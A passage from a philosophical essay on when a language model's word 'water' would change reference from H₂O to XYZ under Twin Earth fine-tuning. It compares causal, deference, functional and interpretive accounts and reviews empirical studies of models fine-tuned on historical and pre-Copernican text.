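If the dominant source is the one with more than half the influence, "water" refers to H₂O by the equal count and to XYZ by the fading count, even though the model's weights are the same. Inspecting the model more closely would not settle which count is right, because the two counts use different definitions of dominance. A theory that appeals to a dominant source therefore needs to specify which definition it uses.

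Counting every use equally ignores that later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. But fading has awkward results too. If each use left the earlier ones with 0.999997 of their influence instead of 0.99999, Earth's share at the end would be about 55%, so the word's reference would depend on the sixth decimal place of a number that nobody has measured. In a real model, the rate of fading would presumably depend in part on the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. A developer could then make the switch happen sooner by changing the learning rate, even with the same text. This may be less strange than it sounds, since Koch and Wiegmann say that people's memory affects when a word changes, and a forgetful traveler would presumably switch sooner.

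More worryingly, fading would also discount most of the text from Earth. By the end of pretraining, the latest 100,000 uses of "water" would have about 63% of the influence, and the 199.9 million before them would have only 37%. The word's reference would then depend mostly on the text that came last, even if the developer had shuffled the text.

Evans would not have accepted either count as it stands, because he thought dominance was not purely a matter of quantity. He also thought a complete switch required much more than a majority, since the use of a name remained confused as long as "any serious quantity" of information from the old source was left. The remaining share of 13.5% seems serious, so even with fading, the model's "water" would end up referring to neither liquid. If the limit for a serious quantity were 1%, another invented figure, a complete switch would take about 460,500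 Twin Earth uses, more than twice as many as the fine-tuning text contains.

### Between the two liquids

If "water" refers to nothing during this period, the model's sentence "Water is wet" is not true, although both liquids are wet. Hartry Field's idea of partial reference avoids this result. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further issues*, Field argued that there is sometimes no fact about which of two things a term refers to, and that the term then partially refers to both. His example was the Newtonians' word "mass", which partially referred to two quantities that physicists now distinguish, proper mass and relativistic mass.

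One natural way to judge a sentence containing such a word is to count it as true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "Water is wet" is then true and "Water is a metal" is false. "Water is H₂O" and "Water is XYZ" are neither, since each is true on one reading and false on the other. In the matching-text case, nearly every sentence about water in the fine-tuning text is true of both liquids, so the model could go on writing true sentences about cooking and the weather throughout this period. In the differing-text case, the chemical sentences that fine-tuning makes more probable would be neither true nor false until the switch was complete.

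With partial reference, we don't need to find a single step at which the word switches from H₂O to XYZ. But partial reference still has to begin and end somewhere. If a single Twin Earth use were enough to begin it, one stray page from Twin Earth among a trillion tokens would mean that "Water is H₂O" was no longer true. Field's idea therefore needs a threshold too, and we still have to choose between equal and fading counts.

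Michaelson prefers to say that a confused speaker can take part in two practices of using a name at once. When Dias first called the island "Madagascar", he continued the old practice and also started a new one, and the name had a reference relative to each. His remark counts as the start of a practice, rather than just a mistake, because other people went on using the name for the island. Similarly, Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on *Heebie Jeebies* became the first scat music because of what musicians did later.

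People on Twin Earth already have a practice of using "water", so the model doesn't start a new one, but it could take part in both theirs and Earth's. Its "water" would then refer to H₂O relative to Earth's practice and to XYZ relative to Twin Earth's. Michaelson's view allows for a switch, but he doesn't try to say when an old practice gives way to a new one.

### Removing an adapter

A developer can also fine-tune a model by freezing its pretrained weights and training only an adapter, a small set of added weights that she can attach and remove at will. With the adapter attached, the model behaves as if she had fine-tuned it on Twin Earth text in the usual way. Removing the adapter leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. If "water" refers to XYZ while the adapter is attached, does removing it restore the old reference at once?

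Removing the changes made by fine-tuning seems to restore the old meaning of "water". The pretrained weights have never been adjusted on Twin Earth text, so when they produce the word on their own, its history leads back only to H₂O. If Kripke, Evans and Devitt allowed that a model's words refer at all, they would have to agree. The traveler can't recover his old meaning this way, because nobody can remove his years on Twin Earth.

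Michaelson assigns reference to individual utterances, each of which has its own causes, so removing the adapter can affect what a word refers to even though it doesn't change the model's past. A sentence the model writes with the adapter attached has writers on both planets among its causes, while one written without it has only writers on Earth. The result would be different if the history that fixes reference belonged to the model as a whole, as we usually suppose a person's history belongs to the person. Having borrowed the Twin Earth word would then still matter after the adapter was removed.

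The adapter also shows a problem with the fading count. If an adapter run had the effect in the invented example, removing the adapter would raise Earth's share from 13.5% to 100% without any further training. The older text could not really have lost its influence, since the pretrained weights still held everything the model had learned from it. The adapter only changed how that information affected the output. So a theory like Evans's has to say whether dominance concerns the information a model stores or the information that shapes what it writes. If it concerns storage, a complete switch to XYZ may be impossible with an adapter, however long the developer trains it, because the information from Earth stays in the pretrained weights.

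Ordinary fine-tuning is less different from this than it looks. If θ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and θ′ for the weights afterwards, then

θ′ = θ + Δ, where Δ = θ′ − θ.

A developer who has kept a record of Δ can subtract it to recover the pretrained model, apart from rounding. She could also load the old checkpoint. An adapter is smaller and more convenient, but size and convenience don't seem relevant to what a word refers to. If removing an adapter restores the old reference at once, subtracting Δ should too, so one operation could undo a switch that took 69,300 uses of the word.

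Koch mentions that if a user introduces a new name in a conversation, a chatbot may be able to use it to refer to the same thing, but only in that conversation, since chats don't usually become training data. An adapter could make an old word's reference just as temporary, because the developer could attach the adapter for one request and remove it for the next. In the matching-text case, the model might answer "Water is H₂O" both times, falsely with the adapter and truly without it.

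## If community, function or use fixes reference, when does it change?

Some externalists think a word's reference depends on the experts its user relies on, or on samples that set a standard, rather than on the word's history. Others look at what the user's internal states are for, or at which interpretation makes most sense of what the user says. These accounts tend to give similar results for the traveler, who learns, talks and lives in one place at a time. Their results differ more for a model, because its latest training text can come from one planet and its users from the other.

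### Relying on experts

Putnam's word "elm" refers to elms because he relies on other people to tell elms from beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish this reliance on experts from the word's history, because the experts are alive now. On this account, the traveler's word "water" changes reference when he comes to rely on Twin Earth's chemists instead of Earth's.

It is not obvious when a word's reference changes. In *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, the philosopher Henry Jackman discusses an American who moves to Britain, where "chicory" means something different, and who would let a Briton correct her use of the word. Keith Butler had argued that her word therefore switches to the British meaning. Jackman replies that her willingness to be corrected isn't enough for a switch if it depends on her not knowing that the two countries use the word differently. Her word might switch if she talked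 about chicory a good deal in England and no longer did so in North America. If she kept moving between the two, its reference would probably become indeterminate.

The same reasoning applies to chatbots, which often accept corrections from whoever is typing. A user on Earth might get the model to agree that water is H₂O, and a user on Twin Earth might get it to agree that water is XYZ. Neither conversation would show whose experts the model relies on. Taking part in a community's talk is a better test, and the closest equivalent in training is fine-tuning. A single training step on Twin Earth text is like a day trip there, while a long run is more like settling there. If a developer mixed in Earth text to stop the model from forgetting what it had learned, that would be like moving it back and forth between the two planets.

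Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a model may belong to many communities, as people do on a smaller scale. If it does, a clean switch is less likely. A person can usually tell which community she is talking to, but in the matching-text case the model can't. If it belongs to both communities, "water" has two sets of experts who apply it to different liquids, and deferring to experts doesn't settle which liquid the model's word refers to.

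It is also doubtful that a model defers to experts at all. Putnam treats the difference between elms and beeches as a question that botanists can answer for him. A model trained on botanists' text reproduces what they wrote, but that doesn't mean it leaves any question for them to settle. If Twin Earth's chemists changed their minds about which samples were water, the traveler would go along with them once he heard, but a model with frozen weights would use the word as before. Perhaps its developers defer on its behalf, by retraining it when the experts change their minds. An externalist could accept this, but then the switch depends on which experts the developers follow, and fine-tuning is only evidence of which experts those are.

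### Specimens for a model that has none

On Jane Heal's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, people can use words like "water" only because they remember particular specimens and can generally recognize them again. She therefore counts a switch as complete only once specimens from the new place set the standard. Heal (1998) thinks this will probably never happen, and that the traveler confuses two kinds of liquid rather than exchanging one meaning for another.

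A text-only model has had no contact with samples of water, but its training text describes many. It can identify the Dead Sea from a description of a very salty lake between Israel and Jordan, which is a little like remembering a sample. But if Twin Earth's geography matches ours, people there also have a "Dead Sea", filled with XYZ. What the model's "Dead Sea" refers to is then as uncertain as what its "water" refers to.

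Jackman (2015), in *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge*, takes Heal to give special weight to the instances that would come to mind first. This idea is more useful if Twin Earth has its own place names, because a researcher could then ask each checkpoint for examples of water and record when Twin Earth's lakes began to head the list. Earth's lakes would probably stay on the list, though, so this would be evidence of the confusion Heal describes more than of a completed switch.

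A model that accepts photographs might do better. Someone on Twin Earth could show it a photograph of a glass of XYZ, and software could store the picture and retrieve it in later conversations. The whole system would then have something like a remembered specimen, even though the model's weights had not changed.

Without pictures, the model would have to depend on the specimens of the people who wrote its text. To know when its words changed reference, we would then need to know whose specimens it depended on, which is the problem of the two communities again.

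### What training selected for

Some philosophers explain content by function. Suppose a certain brain activity helped ancestral frogs survive because it carried information about flies. The same activity in a frog today then has the function of carrying that information, so it represents a fly, and misrepresents if there is no fly.

Learning can also give a state a function. Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state gets its content during a learning period, while a teacher's corrections tie it to one kind of thing. After that, applying it to anything else is a mistake. Jerry Fodor objected that there is no principled line between learning and later use. He also asked what would have happened if the teacher had come across other samples. A teacher on Earth in 1750 would have called a glass of XYZ "water", so perhaps the pupil learned a concept that covers both H2O and XYZ.

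Developers know exactly when they froze a model's weights, which makes it easier to tell when a learning period ended. But it is unclear whether the learning period for "water" ended with pretraining or started again with fine-tuning. The model's word still refers to H₂O if the period ended with pretraining, but its reference may have switched if fine-tuning started the period again.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of other people, and training or evolution must have selected the state because carrying that information helped. A model trained on text from Twin Earth can easily meet the first condition for XYZ. The second is harder to meet, because next-word prediction rewards matching the text whether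 or not the text is true. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise argues that pretraining stabilizes a tendency to continue text in probable ways, while human feedback selects against answers because of what they mean.

In training with human feedback, people rank a model's answers to the same prompt, often partly by truthfulness. A second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions guide changes to the first model's weights. If these people live on Twin Earth, an answer about water succeeds when it is true of XYZ. The first model's states that help produce such answers persist because they carry information about XYZ.

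On this account, the kind of fine-tuning matters more than the amount. If raters on Earth had already trained the model to give true answers, a trillion words of Twin Earth text might not change what "water" refers to, while a much shorter round of feedback from Twin Earth could. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that predicting text may sometimes be enough, most plausibly for board games, where keeping track of the board helps a model predict legal moves. But in the matching-text case, keeping track of which liquid the writers had would not improve the model's predictions.

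Fodor's problem also arises here. Raters on both planets would prefer "Water puts out fires" to "Water burns", so feedback would preserve the same states on either planet. We could say it selected them for carrying information about XYZ, or about any clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves take seriously the possibility that models divide up the world differently from us. If so, the state behind the word "water" may never have distinguished the two liquids.

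A conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), argues that models are artifacts, so their functions come from what people design, deploy or use them for, not from their training. A part's function is whatever it does to serve that purpose, even if nobody knows the part exists. The abstract compares this with Roman concrete, which lasts in seawater because its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The builders didn't know about the plates, but on this view forming them was still the minerals' function. Similarly, if people use a chatbot to answer questions about H₂O, the parts that help it do so have the function of carrying information about H₂O, whatever its training text was about.

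### The interpretation that fits best

Donald Davidson held that we should interpret a speaker's words so that as many of her beliefs as possible come out true. Jackman adds that some beliefs count for more than others. When two beliefs conflict, the interpreter should preserve the one she would keep if she noticed the conflict, and which one she would keep can vary with the context.

Jackman illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Keith Donnellan. A student meets a man at a party and wrongly takes him for J. L. Aston-Martin, a famous philosopher. The next day he tells his seminar that he met Aston-Martin, which is false because he means the philosopher. When he later tells some friends that Robinson tripped over Aston-Martin's feet, he means the man at the party. Even if the student and the man become close friends, the student's boast about knowing a famous man would still be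 about the philosopher. Jackman thinks the traveler's word "water" works in much the same way. It comes to refer mostly to XYZ, but in increasingly rare contexts it still refers to H₂O, so he agrees with Heal that the switch is never complete.

To apply this to a model, suppose we could give a weight to each sentence about water that the model stands by in some context. Let H be the total weight of the sentences true only of H₂O, and X the total weight of those true only of XYZ. Sentences true of both liquids support both interpretations equally, so they cancel out. In that context, "water" refers to H₂O if H > X and to XYZ if X > H.

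In the matching-text case, the recipes and sea stories are true of both liquids, so they add nothing to H or X. If the model learned "Water is H₂O" in pretraining and still affirms it, no amount of matching text will make its word switch. In the differing-text case, the word switches when the model would reject "Water is H₂O" rather than "Water is XYZ". A researcher could look for this point by telling each checkpoint that the two sentences conflict and asking which one is wrong. On this account, unlike the others, researchers could date the switch from the model's behavior, although the date might depend on how they phrased the question.

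But Putnam's two Oscars accepted the same sentences in 1750, so sentences alone can't tell them apart. An interpreter can do so by looking at which liquid each calls "water". A text-only model can't point at anything, but its users can tell it about the liquid in front of them. Rhee argues that we judge what other speakers refer to from public evidence, such as how they answer questions, accept corrections and keep to a topic. Where the model's conversations take place seems relevant to that evidence. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg suggests that we start by interpreting the traveler's words according to his current environment, unless we have a reason not to, such as his having only just arrived.

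Making as many sentences true as possible can also give a word a reference that makes those sentences true only by coincidence. The hoaxers on Earth made up XYZ and wrote the same chemistry books as Twin Earth's chemists. If XYZ happens to exist on a planet that nobody has ever contacted, a model trained on the hoaxers' books would come out as right about XYZ, although nobody behind its training text had ever encountered it. To avoid this, an interpreter has to consider only things with some causal connection to the model's words, so reference still depends partly on the words' history.

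### Letting later use decide

Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, argues that how people use a word later can help settle what it meant before. He imagines an island where birds are the only things that fly and a man called Edwin uses the word "ave" for them. If Edwin first sees an airplane in the sky, he will call it an ave, and when it lands he will conclude that some aves aren't alive. If he first sees one on the ground, he will say it isn't an ave, and when it takes off he will conclude that things other than aves can fly. Either way, he will think he has always used the word like that, and Jackman thinks he would be right.

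On Jackman's view, later use can help settle what a word meant earlier without changing the past. He compares this with a claim made in 1995 that Clinton would be re-elected in 1996. The election settled whether the claim was true, but it didn't change anything that had happened in 1995. He also limits the role of later use to selecting among meanings that fitted the earlier use reasonably well. For example, "girl" once applied to boys as well, and the word's later narrowing doesn't mean that the people who used it that way were mistaken.

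Later use could affect what a word means even for a frozen model. If one of Edwin's neighbors relies on him for the word and dies before the first airplane arrives, Edwin's later decision still settles what the neighbor meant. A retired model is in a similar position, because other people can go on using the word after the model stops.

It is less clear that this would help a model trained on text from two planets. Jackman contrasts Edwin with someone who unknowingly uses one name for a pair of twins. Edwin has one source of information and two ways to describe it, so later use can settle which description applies. The person who confuses the twins has two sources, as the fine-tuned model does, and Jackman says that the name is then permanently indeterminate. He also holds that a practice doesn't survive a split, so if the two planets came to use the model's word differently, neither planet's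 use would settle what the word had meant all along.

A commercial decision wouldn't settle the matter either. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman separates changes that people make for the sake of knowledge from those they make for practical reasons, and says only the first kind can affect what words meant earlier. A developer who relaunched the model for customers on Earth would presumably be making a practical change.

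### Fine-tuned on Twin Earth, used on Earth

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on Twin Earth text, has raters there grade its answers, and then releases it only on Earth. A man in Leeds asks how to get the water out of his flooded cellar. The model tells him to pump the water out slowly so the walls don't collapse.

If training gives the model's states their functions, its word "water" may refer to XYZ, in which case its advice to the user is about a liquid that isn't in his cellar. The advice does him no harm, because the two liquids behave alike. If deployment gives the states their functions, the word refers to H₂O, because he is using the model to deal with H₂O. An interpreter would probably also take the word to refer to H₂O, since the conversation is about his cellar. If reference depends on deference to experts, the word refers to H₂O if the model now relies on the experts its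 users rely on, and to XYZ if it still relies on the experts behind its latest training text.

Someone who favors XYZ could make this less odd by pointing out that the man's question helped cause the reply. The model may have taken both the word "water" and its reference from his prompt. This is plausible for the advice about his cellar, but it doesn't work if he asks for an interesting fact and the model brings up water by itself.

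In the differing-text case, the disagreement affects what counts as an error. Suppose a girl on Earth asks the same model what water is made of, and it answers "XYZ". The model has misrepresented H₂O on the deployment account, but on the training account it may have said something true about XYZ that she is bound to misunderstand. The abstract on deployment functions argues that researchers who study models' internals usually want to explain how well the models do the jobs people now give them. For that purpose, it is more useful to call the model's answer a mistake.

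The deployment account is less convincing for slow switching, because it allows a switch to be immediate. A developer could change what "water" refers to by offering the same weights to new customers. Two copies running at the same moment on the two planets could have identical internal states that represent different liquids. A model redeployed on its original planet would regain its old word immediately, while a traveler who came home after forty years would not. Perhaps artifacts do differ from people in this way. If so, the traveler's case is weak evidence about when a model's words change.

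The table below applies if the model's words refer and only people on Earth had trained and used it before fine-tuning. The last column describes the model after long fine-tuning and then use by people on Twin Earth with its weights frozen.

| Account | Before fine-tuning | After one step | After long fine-tuning | After use on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke's chain | H₂O | H₂O | H₂O, unless fine-tuning counts as borrowing the word afresh | No change |
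| Koch's borrowing through training | H₂O | No clear verdict | No clear verdict | No change |
| Evans's dominant source | H₂O | H₂O | Neither liquid, then XYZ if almost no information from Earth remains | No change |
| Devitt's groundings | H₂O | H₂O | Indeterminate, then XYZ, if the model borrows the writers' groundings | No change |
| Michaelson's practices | H₂O | H₂O, perhaps XYZ as well | H₂O in Earth's practice, XYZ in Twin Earth's | No change |
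| Deference to experts | H₂O | H₂O | Indeterminate, or XYZ if the model now relies on Twin Earth's experts | XYZ more likely |
| Heal's specimens, if the model can borrow them | H₂O | H₂O | The two liquids confused | Still confused |
| Function from training | H₂O | H₂O | XYZ if raters on Twin Earth graded answers for truth, otherwise probably H₂O | No change |
| Function from deployment | H₂O | Depends on the intended use | Depends on the intended use | XYZ |
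| Best interpretation | H₂O | H₂O | H₂O with matching text, mostly XYZ with differing text | Mostly XYZ |
| Jackman's later use | H₂O | Not yet settled | Not yet settled, or permanently indeterminate | XYZ since fine-tuning, or permanently indeterminate |

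## Does fine-tuning replace the old content, add a second or blend them?

If long fine-tuning on Twin Earth text makes the model's word "water" refer to XYZ, the old content might be gone, or the word might still express it on some occasions. The same two possibilities arise for the traveler after ten years on Twin Earth. When he asks a waiter for water, he is asking for XYZ, and he gets it. If he then mentions the water he swam in as a boy, is he talking about H₂O, or about XYZ, which he had never touched at the time?

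According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think the new concept wholly replaces the old one. Others think the traveler keeps the old concept and gains a second, though he can't tell the two apart. On this view, called addition, his word "water" becomes ambiguous. The philosopher Sven Bernecker surveys other possibilities in *Memory* (2010). The new concept might be disjunctive, covering anything that is either H₂O or XYZ. The traveler might express two concepts every time he says "water". Or there might be no fact about which concept he expresses.

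| Reading | "Water" in talk about the new environment | "Water" in talk about the old one | "Water is H₂O" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | XYZ | XYZ | False |
| Addition | XYZ | H₂O | True or false, depending on the concept expressed |
| Disjunctive concept only | Either liquid | Either liquid | False, because some water is XYZ |
| Indeterminacy | No fact about which liquid | No fact about which liquid | Neither true nor false, if the word partially refers to both |

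A disjunctive concept blends the two contents, but its meaning is fully settled. "Jade", for example, covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so "Jade is jadeite" is false, and it is correct to call a piece of either mineral jade.

If the model borrows its concepts from the people who wrote its text, it can't have borrowed a disjunctive concept of water, because none of them had one. Writers on Earth used "water" only for H₂O, and writers on Twin Earth only for XYZ. Burge held for much the same reason that his second patient had no thoughts about arthritis. A disjunctive concept is easier to defend if content depends on what training selected for. In the matching-text case, every fine-tuning sentence is true of both liquids, so nothing in the text would select for telling them apart.

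### Can new text take an old concept away?

Philosophers have disagreed about replacement and addition without much evidence on either side. Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, quotes Burge's later remark about his own case, "Cohabitation was always the assumed case". Burge explained that he hadn't discussed replacement in 1988 because he found it clearly implausible. Boghossian assumed replacement in his argument against self-knowledge, although he thought addition was coherent and more interesting. Gibbons observed that it is easy to see how contact with a new substance could give someone a new concept, but hard to see how it could take one away.

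Peter Ludlow, a philosopher who defends replacement, answered that a speaker's current environment determines the contents of his current thoughts, so the traveler's earlier contents must fade once he has new causal and social relations. Kraay prefers addition, largely because replacement creates problems for memory, but points out that Burge and Ludlow both make empirical claims without scientific support. Settling this part of the dispute might require scientific evidence.

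Gibbons's observation is less persuasive for a model. Swimming in XYZ doesn't change the traveler's memories of swimming in H₂O, but ordinary fine-tuning could overwrite some of what the model learned about water on Earth. Researchers can test whether it does.

### Telling which concept a sentence expresses

If the traveler has two concepts under one word, something has to determine which one he expresses on a given occasion. Heal showed that this can be hard to settle even for a single sentence. Suppose the traveler says that he now drinks only water, but that years ago he drank water with gin in it. If we start from the first "water", which is about the liquid he drinks now, and assume that he means the same by the second, both refer to XYZ and he is wrong about what he used to drink. If we start from the second, which reports a memory of Earth, both refer to H₂O and he is wrong about what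 he drinks now. Neither starting point is obviously the right one, and Heal thought that the better reading could depend on what we wanted it for.

Goldberg (2005), in *(Nonstandard) lessons of world-switching cases*, offered tentative guidelines, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His default is to interpret the traveler's words by the traveler's current environment. There might be exceptions if the traveler arrived recently, if his reasons for a belief make sense only if the belief is about Earth, or if he means to report a particular event he remembers from Earth. It is less clear that either of the last two conditions is enough alone. Goldberg suggests that either is enough if the traveler would also reject the Twin Earth reading of his words once told about the switch.

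We can treat the planet that the model's latest training text came from as its current environment. In the matching-text case, the recipes and sea stories from Twin Earth contain no chemistry. If the fine-tuned model writes "Water is H₂O", all the support for that sentence comes from chemistry written on Earth, so the exception about reasons applies. The sentence could then be about H₂O, and true, even if "water" has come to refer to XYZ in sentences about soup. A similar exception seems reasonable when the model reports a flood that only its pretraining text described, even though a model doesn't remember events.

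To apply Goldberg's further condition, a researcher would have to tell the model about its training and ask which liquid it had meant. A traveler could at least answer from his own memories and plans, but the model might give either answer, depending on which one the question suggested. In that case the default reading would stand, and the word would refer to XYZ.

Goldberg's guidelines allow fine-tuning to add a second content, but they don't depend on the model detecting any difference between the two. In the matching-text case, the model could have two contents for "water" with nothing inside it to distinguish them, and only an interpreter who knew the history of its text could tell which content a given use had.

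### One word or two?

It may be a mistake to say that the word "water" changes its reference at all. Miller (2025) points out in *'Water' and 'Water'* that Putnam's argument treats the word on Earth and the word on Twin Earth as one word with two meanings. Most philosophers who study what words are would disagree.

Miller considers several ways of deciding when two utterances are uses of the same word. If the test is sameness of meaning, the two planets have different words, since on Putnam's account the meanings differ. Sameness of sound would give them one word, but it would also mean that a speaker with a cold was using a different word from the one he used last week. A more popular view is that uses belong to the same word if they share a historical origin. The two planets have separate histories, so on this view they have two words that happen to sound alike.

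If a word's origin determines its reference, fine-tuning doesn't change what any word refers to. The model first learned Earth's word and then Twin Earth's, which are spelled the same, like the two English words "bank". Replacement would mean that the model had stopped using Earth's word, and addition would mean that it now used both.

Spelling is a doubtful test of whether the model has one word or two. By that test, it has had one word all along, since it receives the same token for "water" from either planet. But many models have separate tokens for "water" and "Water", and hardly anyone would call those different words. The speaker who has a cold raises the same problem.

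Miller also mentions a case in which the liquid on Earth miraculously turns into XYZ and nobody notices. Uses of "water" before and after the miracle have the same origin, so "water" could be a single word whose reference changes, unless people count as naming XYZ afresh when they keep using the word. Pretraining a model on text from before the miracle and fine-tuning it on later text would give a clearer case of one word switching reference than the two-planet case does.

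We can describe the model as having one word with two meanings or two words with one meaning each, but neither description determines whether a particular sentence, such as "Add a cup of water", is about H₂O, XYZ, both or neither.

### Travelers and natives

Historical text can stand in for text from Twin Earth, which is imaginary. English from 1800 has the same origins as English today, and many of its words have since gained or lost a meaning. Researchers who want a model to write like someone from 1800 can fine-tune a modern model on text from the period, or train a new model on that text alone. The fine-tuned model is like the traveler, while the new model is like someone born on Twin Earth, who never had any other concept of water. If fine-tuning replaced old content completely, the two models should end up much alike.

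Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared training from scratch with fine-tuning in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*. They divided books from 1750 to 1940 into five periods, with 10 million tokens of training text for each. They trained small models of 345 million weights from scratch on each period's text, and also fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a modern model with about 8 billion weights, on the same text.

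To test which meanings the models had, they took example sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which gives the year each sense of a word first appeared. They cut each sentence off just before the word being tested and checked whether that word was among the model's 100 most probable completions. After filtering, they had about 14,600 sentences. A model trained only on text from 1750 to 1820 should do poorly on senses that appeared after 1820.

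One sentence is about police towing a car to a car pound, a sense the dictionary dates to 1970. The Llama model fine-tuned on text from 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" first, while none of the models trained from scratch on text from the same period ranked it in their top 100. The fine-tuning text couldn't have contained this sense, so the fine-tuned model must have kept it from pretraining.

A right answer doesn't always show that a model already had the later sense. In another sentence, someone has won three gold medals "and a silver", and the models trained from scratch also ranked "silver" fairly high, probably because "gold" made it easy to guess. They even did well on "the end of the line" in a figurative sense from 1948, though the phrase never occurs in their training text. Fittschen and colleagues suggest that older uses, such as a family line that ends, helped the models with the newer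 one.

A stronger model will also guess more words correctly in general. To allow for this, they calculated

normalized leakage = (share of later senses completed) / (share of earlier senses completed),

counting a sense as completed if the right word was in the top 100. The fine-tuned models still leaked more than the models trained from scratch. Size doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because a smaller model of the same design as the ones trained from scratch also leaked more when it had been pretrained on modern text and then fine-tuned.

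The history of "cholera" is closer to Putnam's and Burge's examples. The word once covered various illnesses of the stomach and bowels, and later came to mean one human disease caused by a particular germ. An 1837 sense applies it to a disease of pigs. The models trained from scratch ranked "cholera" about 12th for this sentence in the earliest period and outside the top 100 in the latest, though the rank rose and fell in between. The fine-tuned models ranked it between 11th and 19th in every period, close to its rank of 8th in Llama before fine-tuning. The change in usage therefore affected the models trained from scratch but hardly affected the fine-tuned ones, though this is only one sentence.

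Style changes more easily than this. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They had trained another model to estimate when a text was written, and its estimates for the fine-tuned model's output had nearly the same spread as its estimates for real prose from the period.

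They then chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was about beriberi, a nutritional deficiency that writers at the time often blamed on a fungus. They wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned models on the questions and answers, testing each model only on questions it had not trained on. Experts then saw four answers to a question and tried to pick the one from a period book. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and the answers of two modern models without fine-tuning 10% and 4% of the time. The fine-tuned model was much more convincing than the other two, but experts could still often tell its answers from the real passages. We can't tell from the test whether they noticed a modern idea or just clumsy writing.

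Researchers have since trained larger natives. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 7.24 billion weights, trained on 54 billion tokens from before 1913. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930. Models pretrained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they gave to the right answers, but commercial models did better when the models had to write answers freely. The result of comparing a traveler with a native can therefore depend on whether researchers look at probabilities or at finished text.

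Old content could also be expected to survive in the comparison by Fittschen and colleagues, because they fine-tuned Llama with adapters, which left everything it had learned about car pounds in its pretrained weights. They also used only ten million tokens, whereas a modern model's pretraining text has trillions. Fine-tuning all the weights for much longer might remove more. Even so, continued pretraining seems to leave some of the old period's content in place. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites earlier work on eight tasks in which continued pretraining recovered only part of the performance that models lost when their training text and test text came from different times.

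### An old astronomy in a modern model

Single-word completions reveal little about how a model explains things. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, fine-tuned a modern model on pre-Copernican astronomy, including works by Ptolemy and Aristotle, to see whether it would start to put the Earth at the center of the universe.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which had presumably learned plenty of modern astronomy in pretraining. De Bernardis trained one adapter for 500 steps and another for 1,000. He gave the original model and both fine-tuned versions the same 112 unfinished sentences, such as one about why planets sometimes seem to move backward, and collected five continuations of each. Another language model labeled all 560 continuations from each version as Earth-centered, Sun-centered or with no clear position. It separately labeled whether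 the explanation used premodern ideas, such as celestial spheres and epicycles, or modern ones, such as planets orbiting the Sun.

| Share of continuations | Original model | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premodern framing | 35.2% | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| Earth-centered | 8.2% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Sun-centered | 21.4% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Earth-centered, among those with premodern framing | 24.3% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
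| Sun-centered, among those with premodern framing | 12.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Sun-centered, among those with modern framing | 68.7% | 71.0% | 66.7% |

(For premodern framing in the original model, De Bernardis also gives 30.9%, the figure he uses with the shares in the last three rows.)

Earth-centered answers nearly doubled, but they made up about the same share of premodern answers as before. Since almost no answers without premodern framing were Earth-centered,

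P(Earth-centered) ≈ P(Earth-centered | premodern) × P(premodern).

For the original model this gives 0.243 × 0.309, or about 7.5%, and after 1,000 steps it gives 0.235 × 0.654, or about 15.4%. Both are close to the measured rates. De Bernardis concludes that fine-tuning mainly made the model more likely to explain things in a premodern way, which it could already do, and had little effect on what it claimed when it did. He found the same pattern with a stricter definition of the labels. He warns against saying that the model came to believe in an Earth-centered universe.

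This looks like addition, with the model holding two astronomies and using one or the other depending on context. Before fine-tuning, the model already described spheres turning around the Earth when a sentence sounded old enough. After fine-tuning, it could still explain the Sun's yearly path by the Earth's motion, in medieval-sounding prose.

But some of the figures fit this picture less well. Among answers with premodern framing, the Sun-centered share fell from 12.7% to 2.2%, so fine-tuning did change what the model claimed within that framing. Most of the difference went to answers with no clear position. The last row of the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers few answers. If only 2.7% of 560 answers were Sun-centered, that is about 15 answers. Even if all 15 had modern framing, they would be two-thirds of only about 22 answers, so the model could still produce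 modern astronomy but hardly ever did.

De Bernardis also ran the experiment on a model that had little modern astronomy to keep. He trained a small model from scratch on books from which he had tried to remove all astronomy, then fine-tuned it on mostly premodern astronomical text. Earth-centered answers fell from 3.3% to 1.9%, while answers with no clear position rose from 41% to about 55%. The small model often wrote badly, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that both models may have learned from the old books to hedge more than to take a side. The modern astronomy Qwen had kept might not be the reason it didn't put the Earth at the center more often.

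How far the model seems to have switched also depends on how it is prompted. De Bernardis wrote the unfinished sentences in an old-fashioned style, which encouraged premodern answers. Premodern framing rose only from 3.6% to 7.1% on the general sentences, but from 38.5% to 90% on direct questions about astronomy.

### Teaching a model false facts

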